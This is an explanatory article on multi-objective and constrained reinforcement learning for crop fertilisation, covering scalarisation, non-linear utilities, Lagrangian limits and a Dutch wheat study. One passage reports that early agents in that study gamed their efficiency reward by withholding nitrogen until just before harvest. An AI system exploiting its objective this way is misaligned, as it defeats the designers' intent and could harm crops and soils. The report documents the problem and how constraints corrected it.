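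They give a formula for the probability to use in that state, which may differ from the share of time the designers want. For example, two policies for a year-round irrigation system might differ only in how much water they apply when the soil is dry. The soil is dry again ten days after a heavy watering and five days after a light one. To spend 64% of its time in the cycles that follow heavy waterings, the agent should choose a heavy watering with a probability of only 47%, because those cycles last twice as long as the others.

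### Why weights still have trouble reaching the mixtures

Convexity guarantees that a suitable set of weights exists, but an algorithm may still fail to find a particular mixture. At λ = 1.455, B, D and every mixture of the two have the same score. The algorithm could return any of them, but it will probably return B or D because many standard algorithms favour deterministic policies. D alone is best at a slightly lower λ and B alone is best at a slightly higher one, so no value of λ makes the 64% mixture the only best policy.

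Lu and colleagues identify both problems, the preference for deterministic policies and the tendency of almost all weights to lead to a corner. To fix them, they add a small bonus for randomness to the reward for every objective. They measure randomness by *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the flat edges of the attainable set outwards, so each choice of weights has a single best outcome and a small change in the weights no longer makes the outcome jump.

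Suppose an agent chooses only between B and D on the menu, and its bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of that choice. Its best policy is to choose D 65% of the time at λ = 1.4 and 38% of the time at λ = 1.5. Without the bonus, the best share of D falls from 100% to zero as λ passes 1.455.

Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL, an algorithm based on this idea, on four simulated walking and running robots. They trained each method five times and tested it with randomly chosen weights. CAPQL achieved higher average returns than two earlier weighted-sum methods on all four tasks, and trained more stably. On the one task where they varied the size of the bonus, the largest setting made the final policy worse because the agent was partly optimising for randomness instead of the real objectives. The test measured average weighted returns, so it is better evidence that CAPQL learns stably than that it can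 find specific mixtures.

Qiu and colleagues prefer Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear formula that can select individual points on a flat edge. It also reaches policies in a dent, like C, when randomising is not allowed.

### When an average is not good enough

Mixing works only if the average is what matters, and a patient who objects to random treatment may care about more than that. On a farm, it depends on the pollutant. N2O spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a kilogram does about as much harm whichever field it comes from. Nitrate, however, may pollute a particular well or stream. People who drink from a well beside the most heavily fertilised fields gain little from low leaching on the other side of the farm. The 8.5-tonne contract raises a similar problem. If it applies to the farm's average, a mixture of B and D can meet it with less N2O than C. If it applies to every field,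 B does not meet it and C is again the best choice.

A farmer with only one small field may be unable to split it between B and D, but could alternate between them from year to year, which requires no randomness. Roijers and colleagues describe a simple problem with three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a return of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. Repeating any single action can't achieve this, so alternating can sometimes remove a dent in the front without randomness.

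These rewards don't account for how one season affects the next. Nitrogen left in the soil after a year of D could change both the yield and the emissions of B the following year, so the farmer would have to simulate the whole rotation to find its average. A tenant who is leaving after one harvest can't average over later years.

### What an experiment reveals about weights and learning

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares scalarised methods with a method based on Pareto dominance. In its first test, Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine through a small grid. More valuable treasures lie further away, and each step subtracts one point from a second objective. The version used in the paper has ten Pareto-optimal solutions and a front that curves inwards.

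Shah and Jeewa trained one version of Q-learning with linear scalarisation and another with Chebyshev scalarisation. Each used eleven weight settings, spaced 0.1 apart, with 400,000 training steps per setting. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, stores several value vectors for each action and keeps those that no other vector dominates, so it needs no weights and can learn many policies in one run. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

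| Method | Solutions found (out of 10) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev weights | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

*Hypervolume* is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. The full front also scores 801.8, to one decimal place. Linear weights reached 97% of that score with only two solutions, so a set of solutions can have a high hypervolume and still leave large gaps in the front.

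Linear weights would have given a poor result however well the agent learned. The two solutions it found were the extremes of the front, with discounted treasure values of 1 and 18.61 and discounted times of 1 and 8.64. Every intermediate solution that Shah and Jeewa list lies below the straight line between these two. For example, one has a treasure value of 6.78 and a time of 7.46. No choice of weights would rank any of these intermediate solutions first.

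The missing solutions would also matter less if mixing policies were acceptable. Heading for each extreme half the time gives an average treasure of 9.8 at a cost of 4.8, which is better on both objectives than the solution worth 6.78. Pareto Q-learning's advantage therefore matters most to someone who needs a single deterministic policy.

The result for Chebyshev weights is better evidence that learning failed, because the formula can in principle reach solutions in a dent. Eleven settings might still have missed some of these solutions, but Shah and Jeewa also observed that the agents found some solutions during training and later lost them. This can be harmless with linear weights, since an agent should abandon an intermediate solution when it finds an extreme with a higher score. It is more worrying with Chebyshev weights because the formula isn't additive, so Q-learning's step-by-step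 updates may not lead to the policy with the best overall score.

In the second test, Four-Room, the agent has three objectives and collects different shapes from a larger grid. For 64 weight settings, the results table lists 12 solutions found with linear weights and 9 with Chebyshev weights, but the text gives 14 and 11. Linear weights also had the higher hypervolume, 71.4 against 49. The true front is unknown, and Shah and Jeewa did not run Pareto Q-learning because its tables would have been too large. Their conclusion that researchers should move towards methods that learn many policies at once is therefore based mainly on Deep Sea Treasure, whose front is about as unfavourable to weighted sums as possible.

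### The shape of yield and emission fronts

Whether the front for crop management has dents like the one around C is an empirical question. If the farmer chooses only the total nitrogen dose, there is good reason to expect none. Yield flattens out as the dose rises, while N2O usually climbs faster and faster, so each extra kilogram of N2O comes with less additional grain than the one before, and the front bulges outwards.

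Todman, Coleman and colleagues (2019) studied British wheat in more detail in *Multi-objective optimization as a tool to identify possibilities for future agricultural landscapes*. They simulated clay, sandy clay and sandy loam soils over nine seasons. A management plan could include up to nine fertiliser applications, each of up to 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and up to 3 tonnes of manure per hectare. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered the plans and kept those that no other plan dominated. The objectives were yield, N2O, soil carbon and two measures of how efficiently the crop used nitrogen.

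On all three soils, the lowest possible N2O emissions rose roughly linearly with yield until yield neared its maximum, then climbed steeply.

| Soil | Highest yield (t/ha) | Share of highest yield at which N2O starts to climb steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Clay | 8.7 | 90% |
| Sandy clay | 7.0 | 85% |
| Sandy loam | 7.5 | 88% |

Todman and colleagues cite two other studies with similar thresholds, one of which found the lowest greenhouse gas emissions per tonne of wheat at 91% of potential yield.

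A front with this shape has no large dent, which is encouraging for weighted sums, but the straight section causes the same problem as the edge between B and D. At an exchange rate equal to its slope, every plan on it has the same score. At a slightly lower rate, the best plan is at or beyond the bend, and at a slightly higher rate, it is at the low-yield end. A regulator who gradually raised a charge on N2O might therefore see emissions fall steadily at first, then yields collapse. Anyone who wanted a clay field to produce 70% of its maximum yield would struggle to find the right plan by adjusting λ.

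The evidence is also limited because the fronts come from a simulator and the plans did not respond to the weather, except that an application moved to the next day if it rained. Learned policies that adapt to each season could produce a front with a different shape. Todman and colleagues did not test for small dents, which could appear where the best strategy changes. On clay, for example, the most profitable plans ranged from plenty of fertiliser with no manure to much less fertiliser with a lot of manure. Even if each strategy has a smooth curve, the combined front can have a dent where two curves cross. Their algorithm compared plans by dominance, so it could in principle find plans in such a dent. Gleason and colleagues could not have found such plans for profit and nitrogen losses, because they traced their front by varying a fine, which amounts to a weighted sum.

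Todman and colleagues also looked for the best way to manage equal areas of the three soils together, with 100 plans for each soil and so a million possible combinations. Managing the soils together offered more ways to reduce environmental harm while staying profitable. The profitable combinations nearly always used the most profitable plans on the sandy clay, which had the lowest maximum yield. The clay, which could earn the most, allowed more use of less profitable plans that helped with other objectives. On a farm with varied soils, choosing which fields get B and which get D could therefore produce a better average than assigning them at random.

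## Non-linear utilities and seasons that vary

A weighted sum puts the same value on every kilogram of pollution, which suits some harms but not others. A stream can carry a little nitrate without obvious damage, but algae bloom at higher concentrations, so avoiding a kilogram is worth more when the water is already polluted. A utility function in which the value of a kilogram changes in this way is *non-linear*.

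A tiered charge on N2O is a simple example. Suppose each of the first 2 kg per hectare costs the equivalent of 0.2 tonnes of grain, and each further kilogram costs 3 tonnes. On the invented menu, C then scores 8.8 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 7.8, ahead of B at 7.7 and D at 7.4. This utility ranks C first, although no weighted sum could select it.

Non-linear utilities can also express fairness. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) treat each objective as the benefit to a different person. An equally weighted sum is higher for a policy that gives one person 10 and another nothing than for one that gives both of them 4. They therefore use Nash social welfare, which for two people is the square root of the product of their benefits. It scores the unequal policy 0 and the equal one 4.

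### Staying close to the ideal

*Chebyshev scalarisation* starts from the *ideal point*, which combines the best achievable value of every objective. On the menu this is 10 tonnes of grain with 1 kg of N2O, which no policy achieves. The method calculates how far a policy falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps only the largest result. The best policy is the one that makes this number smallest:

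minimise maxᵢ wᵢ (idealᵢ − valueᵢ)

Tonnes of yield and kilograms of N2O are not comparable, so the table shows each shortfall divided by that objective's range on the front, 4 tonnes for yield and 3 kg for N2O. Both weights are 1.

| Policy | Yield shortfall | N2O shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
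| E | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

C is the best policy, and remains so as long as the N2O weight is between 0.56 and 1.25 times the yield weight. Each of the other four policies is best over some other range of weights, and Qiu and colleagues prove that suitable positive weights exist for every Pareto-optimal policy. If the farmer can mix policies and cares only about averages, the best mix under equal weights is D on 43% of the land and B on the rest, with a largest shortfall of 0.33.

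These weights are harder to interpret than an exchange rate, and the result depends on the ideal point and the ranges. If the designers had never found E, a policy nobody wanted, the best known yield would be 9.6 tonnes, the ranges would shrink to 3.6 tonnes and 1.6 kg, and B would win instead of C. This matters in practice because the ideal point is unknown in realistic problems and the algorithm has to estimate it.

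Keeping only the largest shortfall also causes ties. A policy with C's emissions but only 8.5 tonnes of grain has a largest shortfall of 0.40 too, so it ties with C even though C dominates it. *Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation* removes such ties by replacing the maximum with

τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ × shortfallᵢ / τ)

When τ is small, the largest shortfall still decides most comparisons, but the other shortfalls count a little. At τ = 0.1, C scores 0.43 and the 8.5-tonne policy scores 0.46, so C is better. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) prove in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that each set of positive weights then has exactly one best outcome, which is Pareto-optimal and changes continuously with the weights. The proof requires stochastic policies and a finite number of states and actions.

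A *thresholded lexicographic ordering* ranks the objectives by priority instead of weighting them. It compares policies on the most important objective, but only up to a threshold, and uses the next objective to separate those that tie. With a yield threshold of 8.5 tonnes, C, D, E and F tie, and the ordering selects C because it emits the least N2O of the four. If no policy reaches the threshold, the ordering selects the one with the highest yield, whereas a hard limit would rule out every policy. Below the threshold, however, any gain in grain outweighs any amount of pollution. If the threshold were raised to 8.85 tonnes, C would fall 50 kg short and D would replace it, adding 0.4 kg of N2O.

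### Average seasons and actual seasons

Each point on the Pareto front shows a policy's average yield and emissions, but weather makes every season different. If the utility is non-linear, applying it to each season's results and then averaging can give a different result from applying it to the averages.

Suppose policies P and Q both yield 9 tonnes every year. P always emits 2 kg of N2O, while Q emits either 0 or 4 kg with equal chance. The utility of an outcome is its yield in tonnes, minus 2 if emissions exceed 3 kg. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) is the utility of the average outcome. Both policies average 2 kg, which is below the limit, so both score 9. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) is the average utility of the outcomes. P still scores 9, but Q scores 9 in half the years and 7 in the other half, for an average of 8. SER and ESR always agree when the utility is a weighted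 sum of the objectives.

Variation can sometimes help. If the limit were 1.5 kg, P would exceed it every year and Q only every other year, so P would have an average utility of 7 and Q would have 8. The utility of the average would be 7 for both. Variation is certain not to help only when the utility is *concave*, meaning it has diminishing returns. Fan and colleagues point out that the average utility is then at most the utility of the average.

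The right criterion depends on how the harm arises:

- **A yearly water standard** calls for the average utility, because a clean year does not cancel the previous year's breach. If the standard applied to a ten-year mean, the utility of the average would be a better approximation.
- **A farmer who may go bankrupt** also needs the average utility, since someone who goes out of business after a bad harvest never benefits from the good ones. Savings and debts carry over, so the outcome to judge may be several seasons long.
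- **A gas that accumulates** fits the utility of the average. N2O stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so Q's alternation between 0 and 4 kg does about as much damage as P's steady 2 kg. One farm's emissions are also too small to change the harm per kilogram, so a weighted sum is usually adequate for its N2O.

Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction between two commuters. One has flexible hours, so early days make up for late ones. The other pays a fine for every late arrival, so each journey needs to be on time.

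Sometimes one problem involves several timescales. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulated three workers who share three tasks with different levels of toxic exposure. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day and around 400 in a 30-day month. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, their expected dose is about 17.5 units a day, which is below the daily threshold, but this adds up to 525 over the month, which is above the monthly one.

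Mertens and colleagues trained one policy for each way of applying the utility. The policy that judged each day separately mostly kept workers on tasks suited to their skills. Maximising the average utility of a month led to a rotation that kept all three monthly doses near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. Maximising the utility of the average month protected the two most experienced workers and left the third overexposed. A policy trained on all three measures put the least experienced worker on the worst task even more often. Each policy came from a different algorithm with only three random seeds, so some of the differences may be due to the algorithms. Even so, the daily and monthly doses show that a schedule can be safe on one timescale and harmful on another. Nitrate raises the same problem if a single storm can kill fish and years of moderate leaching can spoil a well.

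### Why the Bellman recursion fails

Q-learning's update is based on the *Bellman equation*, which leaves out rewards already received. With an ordinary return this is harmless, because those rewards add the same amount to the return of every future plan and can't change which plan is best. For a non-linear utility u, however, u(past + future) generally differs from u(past) + u(future).

With the penalty of 2 tonnes for exceeding 3 kg of N2O, the best action can depend on how much the field has already emitted, even when the soil, crop and forecast are identical. For example, another dose in June might add 0.6 tonnes of grain and 1.5 kg of N2O, and without it the field would emit nothing more. If the field has emitted 1 kg so far, the dose brings the total to 2.5 kg and raises utility by 0.6. If it has emitted 2 kg, the total reaches 3.5 kg and utility falls by 1.4. Ordinary Q-learning stores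 one estimate for each state and action, so it chooses the same action in both cases.

Adding the rewards accrued so far to the state solves this problem for the average utility. The two June fields are then in different states, and the agent can learn a separate action for each. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive an extended Bellman equation that includes both the accrued rewards and the time. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that time matters because an agent may reach the same state with the same accrued rewards after different numbers of steps. With discounting, the number of steps changes how much a future reward counts relative to those already received.

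Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, turn the enlarged problem into an ordinary one by changing the reward. Each step's reward becomes the resulting change in utility:

new reward = u(total after this step) − u(total before this step)

For the field that has already emitted 2 kg, the June dose earns a reward of −1.4. When the season's rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the sum equals the utility of the whole season if utility starts at zero. Any standard algorithm can then maximise this sum. The agent also gets feedback throughout the season, whereas earlier methods assigned the whole utility at the end.

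Including running totals in the state makes the state space much larger. Recording N2O in steps of 0.1 kg up to 5 kg multiplies the number of states by about 50, and recording yield in steps of 0.1 tonnes up to 10 tonnes multiplies it by another 100. In this example the agent needs to track only N2O, because yield enters the utility linearly. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for every combination, but it still has to learn from seasons with many different histories. On a real farm, someone also has to estimate how much N2O the field has emitted so far, and the wide error ranges of Wang and colleagues' emission model suggest that this would be difficult.

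### When the average itself is the target

The utility of the average also depends on seasons that could have happened but didn't, so remembering the past does not solve the problem. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a two-stage space journey in which the agent must reach a threshold for success and then minimise travel time.

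A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Each of the two stages has a slow route that always succeeds and a fast route that succeeds 90% of the time, and the whole journey must succeed at least 88% of the time. If the fast route saves more time in the first stage, the best plan is to go fast first and slow second, which succeeds 90% of the time. But once the agent has reached the second stage, the fast route from there also meets the threshold, so the agent learns to take it. Taking the fast route in both stages would succeed only 81% of the time, so the agent has to take the slow route in the first stage and misses the best plan. The accrued rewards do not help, because an agent that took the risky route in the first stage and succeeded has the same record as one that took the safe route.

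Ding tried several remedies for Q-learning on this problem. Redesigning the rewards helped in the original task but did not solve more general versions. Giving the agent statistics about its performance across many episodes also helped, though the agent still did not always find the best policy. Committing to a whole sequence of actions at the start was guaranteed to work, but the number of sequences grows too quickly for larger problems. Random noise in the value estimates also made learning less reliable.

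If policies may be stochastic, it is better to maximise a concave utility over the frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. This problem is convex, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Kubo and colleagues solve it through a series of weighted sums. At each iteration, they measure the slope of the utility with respect to each objective at the current average outcome, use the slopes as temporary weights and improve the policy slightly. If N2O has the largest weighted shortfall, it gets most of the weight until the shortfalls are closer together. They prove that the error after k iterations shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k, given exact calculations and a finite number of states and actions, but they do not extend the proof to the neural-network version.

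### What recent algorithms can guarantee

An agent that learns from simulated seasons has to estimate its average outcome, which introduces another error. The slope of a non-linear utility at a noisy estimate of the average generally differs systematically from the slope at the true average. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal proved in *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, could still come within ε of the best utility, but the number of simulated runs it needed grew as 1/ε⁴.

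In *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) reduce this to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes about 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. Their algorithm usually estimates the slope from a few runs and occasionally from many. It scales the corrections so that the estimate has the same expected value as an estimate from a very large batch. For very smooth utilities, they show that a simpler algorithm achieves the same rate because most of the bias cancels.

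The guarantee requires a concave utility whose slopes change gradually. The plain Chebyshev formula does not qualify, because its slope jumps when the largest shortfall switches from one objective to another. The smooth version qualifies, although a smaller τ makes the slopes change faster and so requires more data. A sudden penalty at 3 kg is neither smooth nor concave. The guarantee also assumes that the policy network is flexible enough to represent a nearly optimal policy.

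Qiu and colleagues handle the plain Chebyshev formula by alternately improving the policy and shifting weight towards the objectives with the largest weighted shortfalls. They also achieve a rate of 1/ε², but only for stochastic policies, and they leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question. This gap is significant because a farmer who can mix B and D has little use for C, and the method does not cover a farmer who needs a single deterministic policy.

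Guarantees for the average utility are harder to obtain. Fan and colleagues prove that approximating the best average Nash welfare beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. Their proof uses an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time in a deterministic environment. An agent that maximised Nash welfare would find the best division of the items, a problem already known to be hard. An efficient algorithm does exist for maximising the Nash welfare of the average outcome, because a stochastic policy can in effect split items between people.

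The problem is more manageable with only a few objectives. Peng and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for smooth utilities when the number of objectives is fixed. Its running time is *pseudopolynomial*, meaning it depends on the size of the numbers involved as well as the size of the problem. Designers could apply it to a limit on N2O by replacing the sudden penalty at 3 kg with a steep ramp, but this would slightly change what the agent optimises.

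Kim and colleagues' AETDICE algorithm can combine both criteria. It applies one or more utilities to each episode, averages the results and then applies a concave function to the averages. In a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers, maximising the average utility produced a policy that served both groups in every episode. Maximising the utility of the average instead produced a policy that served one randomly chosen group per episode, so service was fair only across many episodes. Intermediate settings mixed these behaviours.

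They also trained a simulated walking robot to move efficiently, and it fell in 21.3% of episodes. Adding a utility that penalised each episode in which the robot failed to stay upright long enough reduced this to 1.7%. AETDICE learns from a fixed dataset, which would suit a farm that has past records but can't experiment freely. The records have to include a range of accrued rewards and field conditions. If no record covers a summer after a high-emission spring, the algorithm has little basis for choosing what to do in one.

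## Pollution limits in place of weights

Weighted sums and most non-linear utilities require someone to decide how much grain a kilogram of pollution is worth. Environmental rules often cap the pollution instead and let the farmer grow as much as possible under the cap. Turchetta and colleagues think this approach suits farming because yield, leaching and fertiliser have no common unit, which makes the coefficients of a weighted reward hard to set by intuition. They also think a constraint can express an environmental norm in a more principled way than a negative reward.

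*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises one objective while keeping the others within stated limits. For example:

maximise expected yield, subject to expected N2O ≤ 2.2 kg per hectare

On the invented menu, A, B and C meet this limit, and C has the highest yield of the three at 8.8 tonnes. If only averages matter, the mixture of D on 64% of the land and B on the rest yields more, at 9.02 tonnes. Anyone with the menu can read off these answers, but a learning agent doesn't have one, so it needs a way to search for policies that meet the limit.

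### Raising and lowering the penalty

The usual way is to turn the limit into a penalty and adjust the penalty during training. The *Lagrangian* is the yield minus a charge for exceeding the limit:

L = yield − λ × (N2O − 2.2)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is in tonnes of grain per kilogram, just like an exchange rate. While λ is fixed, the 2.2 only adds a constant, so maximising L is the same as maximising a weighted sum and any standard algorithm can do it. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the policy's average emissions with the limit and updates the multiplier:

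λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average N2O − 2.2))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. λ rises while the policy's pollution is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. The table starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.5 and assumes that the agent finds the best policy on the menu in every round.

| Round | λ | Best policy | N2O (kg/ha) | Over the limit by | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
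| 1 | 0 | E | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | D | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.10 | D | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.30 | D | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.50 | B | 1.5 | −0.7 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 1.15 | D | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.35 |

From round 6 onwards, λ repeats a cycle of eleven rounds, in which D is best seven times and B four times. Over the cycle, yield averages 9.02 tonnes and N2O averages 2.2 kg, exactly as in the best mixture. But no single round produces a policy that solves the problem, because D breaks the limit and B yields less grain than the limit allows.

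Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this pattern is general. If an agent keeps acting while λ keeps updating, its long-run averages meet the limits and its reward comes close to the best possible, with a smaller gap for a smaller η. Stopping at some round and keeping that round's policy does not guarantee this. For example, a robot may have to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, which no fixed combination of rewards can ensure. They propose training a policy that takes λ as an input and continuing to update λ after training. On a farm, λ would rise after a season above the limit and fall after one below it, moving the field between D and B. Averaging over an eleven-year cycle is slow, but a farm with eleven similar fields could get the same result in one season.

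The guarantee also requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit. With a limit of 0.9 kg, none of the available policies would do so. The multiplier would keep rising forever while the agent stayed with A, still over the limit.

### The exchange rate inside a limit

For any λ, the highest attainable value of L is an upper bound on the yield possible under the limit. D gives a bound of 9.2 tonnes at λ = 1, and B gives 9.4 tonnes at λ = 2. The lowest bound, at λ = 1.455, is 9.02 tonnes, which is also the yield of the best mixture. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the lowest bound equals the best constrained result if policies may be stochastic, rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits.

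A farmer who has to pick one policy from the menu gets only C's 8.8 tonnes, which is 0.22 below the bound. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that this gap also disappears for deterministic policies under the extra condition that, roughly, no exact state has a positive probability of occurring. A policy could then use something like the last decimal of a rainfall reading in place of a coin toss.

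Paternain and colleagues conclude that limits and weights trace the same Pareto front. Each limit on the menu therefore has an exchange rate hidden inside it:

| N2O limit (kg/ha) | Best mixture | Implied rate (t of grain per kg of N2O) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | A and B | 4 |
| 1.5 to 2.6 | B and D | 1.455 |
| 2.6 to 4.0 | D and E | 0.286 |
| Above 4.0 | E | 0 |

The implied rate is the grain gained by relaxing the limit slightly. Raising the limit from 2.2 to 2.3 kg, for example, allows another 0.145 tonnes. A government that chose 2.7 kg instead of 2.2 would implicitly value the last kilogram of N2O at about a fifth as much.

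Paternain and colleagues argue that stating a limit is often considerably simpler than choosing a weight. That is plausible, but setting a limit is still a value judgement. Designers can make that judgement explicit by reporting the multiplier, averaged over many rounds because it fluctuates, and asking whoever set the limit whether they accept the trade-off it implies between grain and N2O. Someone who would give up at most 0.4 tonnes of grain to avoid a kilogram of N2O should object to the 2.2 kg limit, which gives up 0.58 tonnes relative to D and avoids only 0.4 kg.

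### Why the multiplier is hard to tune

In practice, an agent improves its policy gradually and estimates emissions from a limited number of simulated seasons. It usually learns two predictors, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A reward critic estimates the future reward from each state, and a cost critic estimates how much of the pollution budget the policy will use. If the cost critic is wrong, the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

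The multiplier can also overshoot. The standard update responds to the running total of past violations, so λ may keep rising after the policy has started to improve. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) addresses this by adding two terms from control engineering, one for the current violation and another for how fast costs are changing. It reports better results on a benchmark of simulated robots, but *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning.

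Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats both earlier updates as special cases. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a delay at the start, when the penalty stays at zero until average costs break the limit and so can lag behind changes in the policy. In a crop simulator, violations during training cause no real pollution, so the swings matter mainly because they affect which policy the designers have when training stops.

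### Nitrogen targets for Dutch wheat

In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) built nitrogen limits into the training of agents for winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands. They used the WOFOST crop model with a newer module that tracks nitrate and ammonium through the soil. Each week the agent could apply up to 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare, in steps of 10 kg.

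Their targets cover two indicators. *Nitrogen use efficiency* is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen supplied, which includes fertiliser, seed and deposition from the air. It should be between 0.5 and 0.9. The surplus, which here also counts seed and deposition as supply, should be between 0 and 40 kg per hectare.

The agent receives its main reward at harvest:

reward = efficiency score × surplus score + yield bonus

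Each score is 1 inside the target range and declines gradually outside it. The yield bonus, usually between 0 and 1, applies only if both indicators are in range. With a surplus of 50 kg and an efficiency of 0.79, the reward is 0.9 however much grain the field produces. Reducing the surplus to 40 kg raises the reward to 1 plus the bonus, or about 2 for a good crop. The reward is formally a non-linear utility of each season's outcome, but the jump makes it act much like a limit.

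Baja and colleagues used the Lagrangian method to apply practical restrictions on fertilising. Their algorithm, a constrained version of PPO (a common method that changes the policy in small steps), penalised more than four nitrogen applications per season and any application before the crop emerged or after it flowered. Early agents had exploited the efficiency target by withholding nitrogen for most of the season and then fertilising just before harvest, which is unrealistic and potentially harmful.

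They trained the agent with ten random seeds and tested it on 39 years of weather, from 1983 to 2021. They compared it with three agents that used rewards from earlier research: the CropGym reward for extra grain growth, a weighted sum of yield, fertiliser and leaching, and profit. The two other benchmarks were standard practice, which is 220 kg in three fixed doses, and an optimiser that plans each season knowing the weather in advance. The table gives medians.

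| Policy | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Efficiency | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency reward | 9.43 | 27 | 0.87 | 190 | 43 |
| Extra-growth reward | 9.61 | 50 | 0.79 | 210 | 48 |
| Yield-and-loss reward | 9.05 | −11 | 1.07 | 140 | 35 |
| Profit reward | 9.93 | 120 | 0.61 | 290 | 46 |
| Standard practice | 9.61 | 53 | 0.78 | 220 | 45 |
| Optimiser with foresight | 9.73 | 40 | 0.83 | 202 | 38 |

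Among the learned policies and standard practice, only the agent with the efficiency reward had both medians in range, but it did not hit both targets reliably. A reward below 1 means the agent missed at least one target, and its median reward was 0.99, so it seems to have missed in about half of the seasons or more. Its efficiency was too high in 10 of the 39 years.

An efficiency above 1 means that the grain removes more nitrogen than the field receives. The yield-and-loss agent had the lowest losses partly because its crop drew on the soil's reserves, which agronomists call *soil mining*. This lowers fertility in later years, but a simulation that ends at harvest doesn't show that. Leaching and gas losses also remove nitrogen from the soil, so even a small positive surplus may not maintain the reserves. For the agent with the efficiency reward, the median loss of 43 kg exceeds the median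 surplus of 27 kg, which suggests that the soil typically ended the season with less nitrogen than it started with.

Oenema, Brentrup and colleagues (2015) point out in *Nitrogen Use Efficiency (NUE)* that soil mining can be useful when a crop takes up mineral nitrogen left over from earlier years, which might otherwise leach. It does harm when the supply from the soil falls too far. On wheat plots at Rothamsted in England that had gone without nitrogen fertiliser for more than 150 years, the soil supplied only about 25 kg per hectare a year, below the 50 to 150 kg that Oenema and colleagues suggest as the ideal range.

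The efficiency range in the Dutch study comes from the same report, which describes its numbers as illustrative and based on expert judgement, and suitable values vary with soil, climate and crop. Fertilizers Europe, an industry association, convened the panel that produced the report, with members from science, government and industry. The panel proposed a maximum surplus of 80 kg, and Baja and colleagues halved it to encourage further reductions. Under the original limit, standard practice would pass in a typical year and produce slightly more grain. Which policy looks best therefore depends heavily on the stricter limit.

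It is less clear that the stricter limit reduces pollution. The agent with the efficiency reward produced 27 kg less surplus and 0.15 tonnes less grain per hectare than standard practice. Its nitrogen losses were only about 4 kg lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of a surplus can stay in the straw or the soil at harvest, and some of it may leach later.

### Why the rival agents missed the same targets

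The rival agents also had Lagrangian constraints on efficiency and surplus, yet the profit agent's median surplus was three times the maximum. Baja and colleagues conclude that the reward gives a stronger learning signal than the constraints, but this result may not show that limits work better inside the reward. They show that the profit agent's cost critic predicted violations of the two targets badly, so its penalties were a poor guide to which doses to avoid. By contrast, the agents with the efficiency and extra-growth rewards complied with the limits on the number and timing of applications in the one season illustrated. A fifth application can be observed immediately, whereas efficiency and surplus are known only at harvest.

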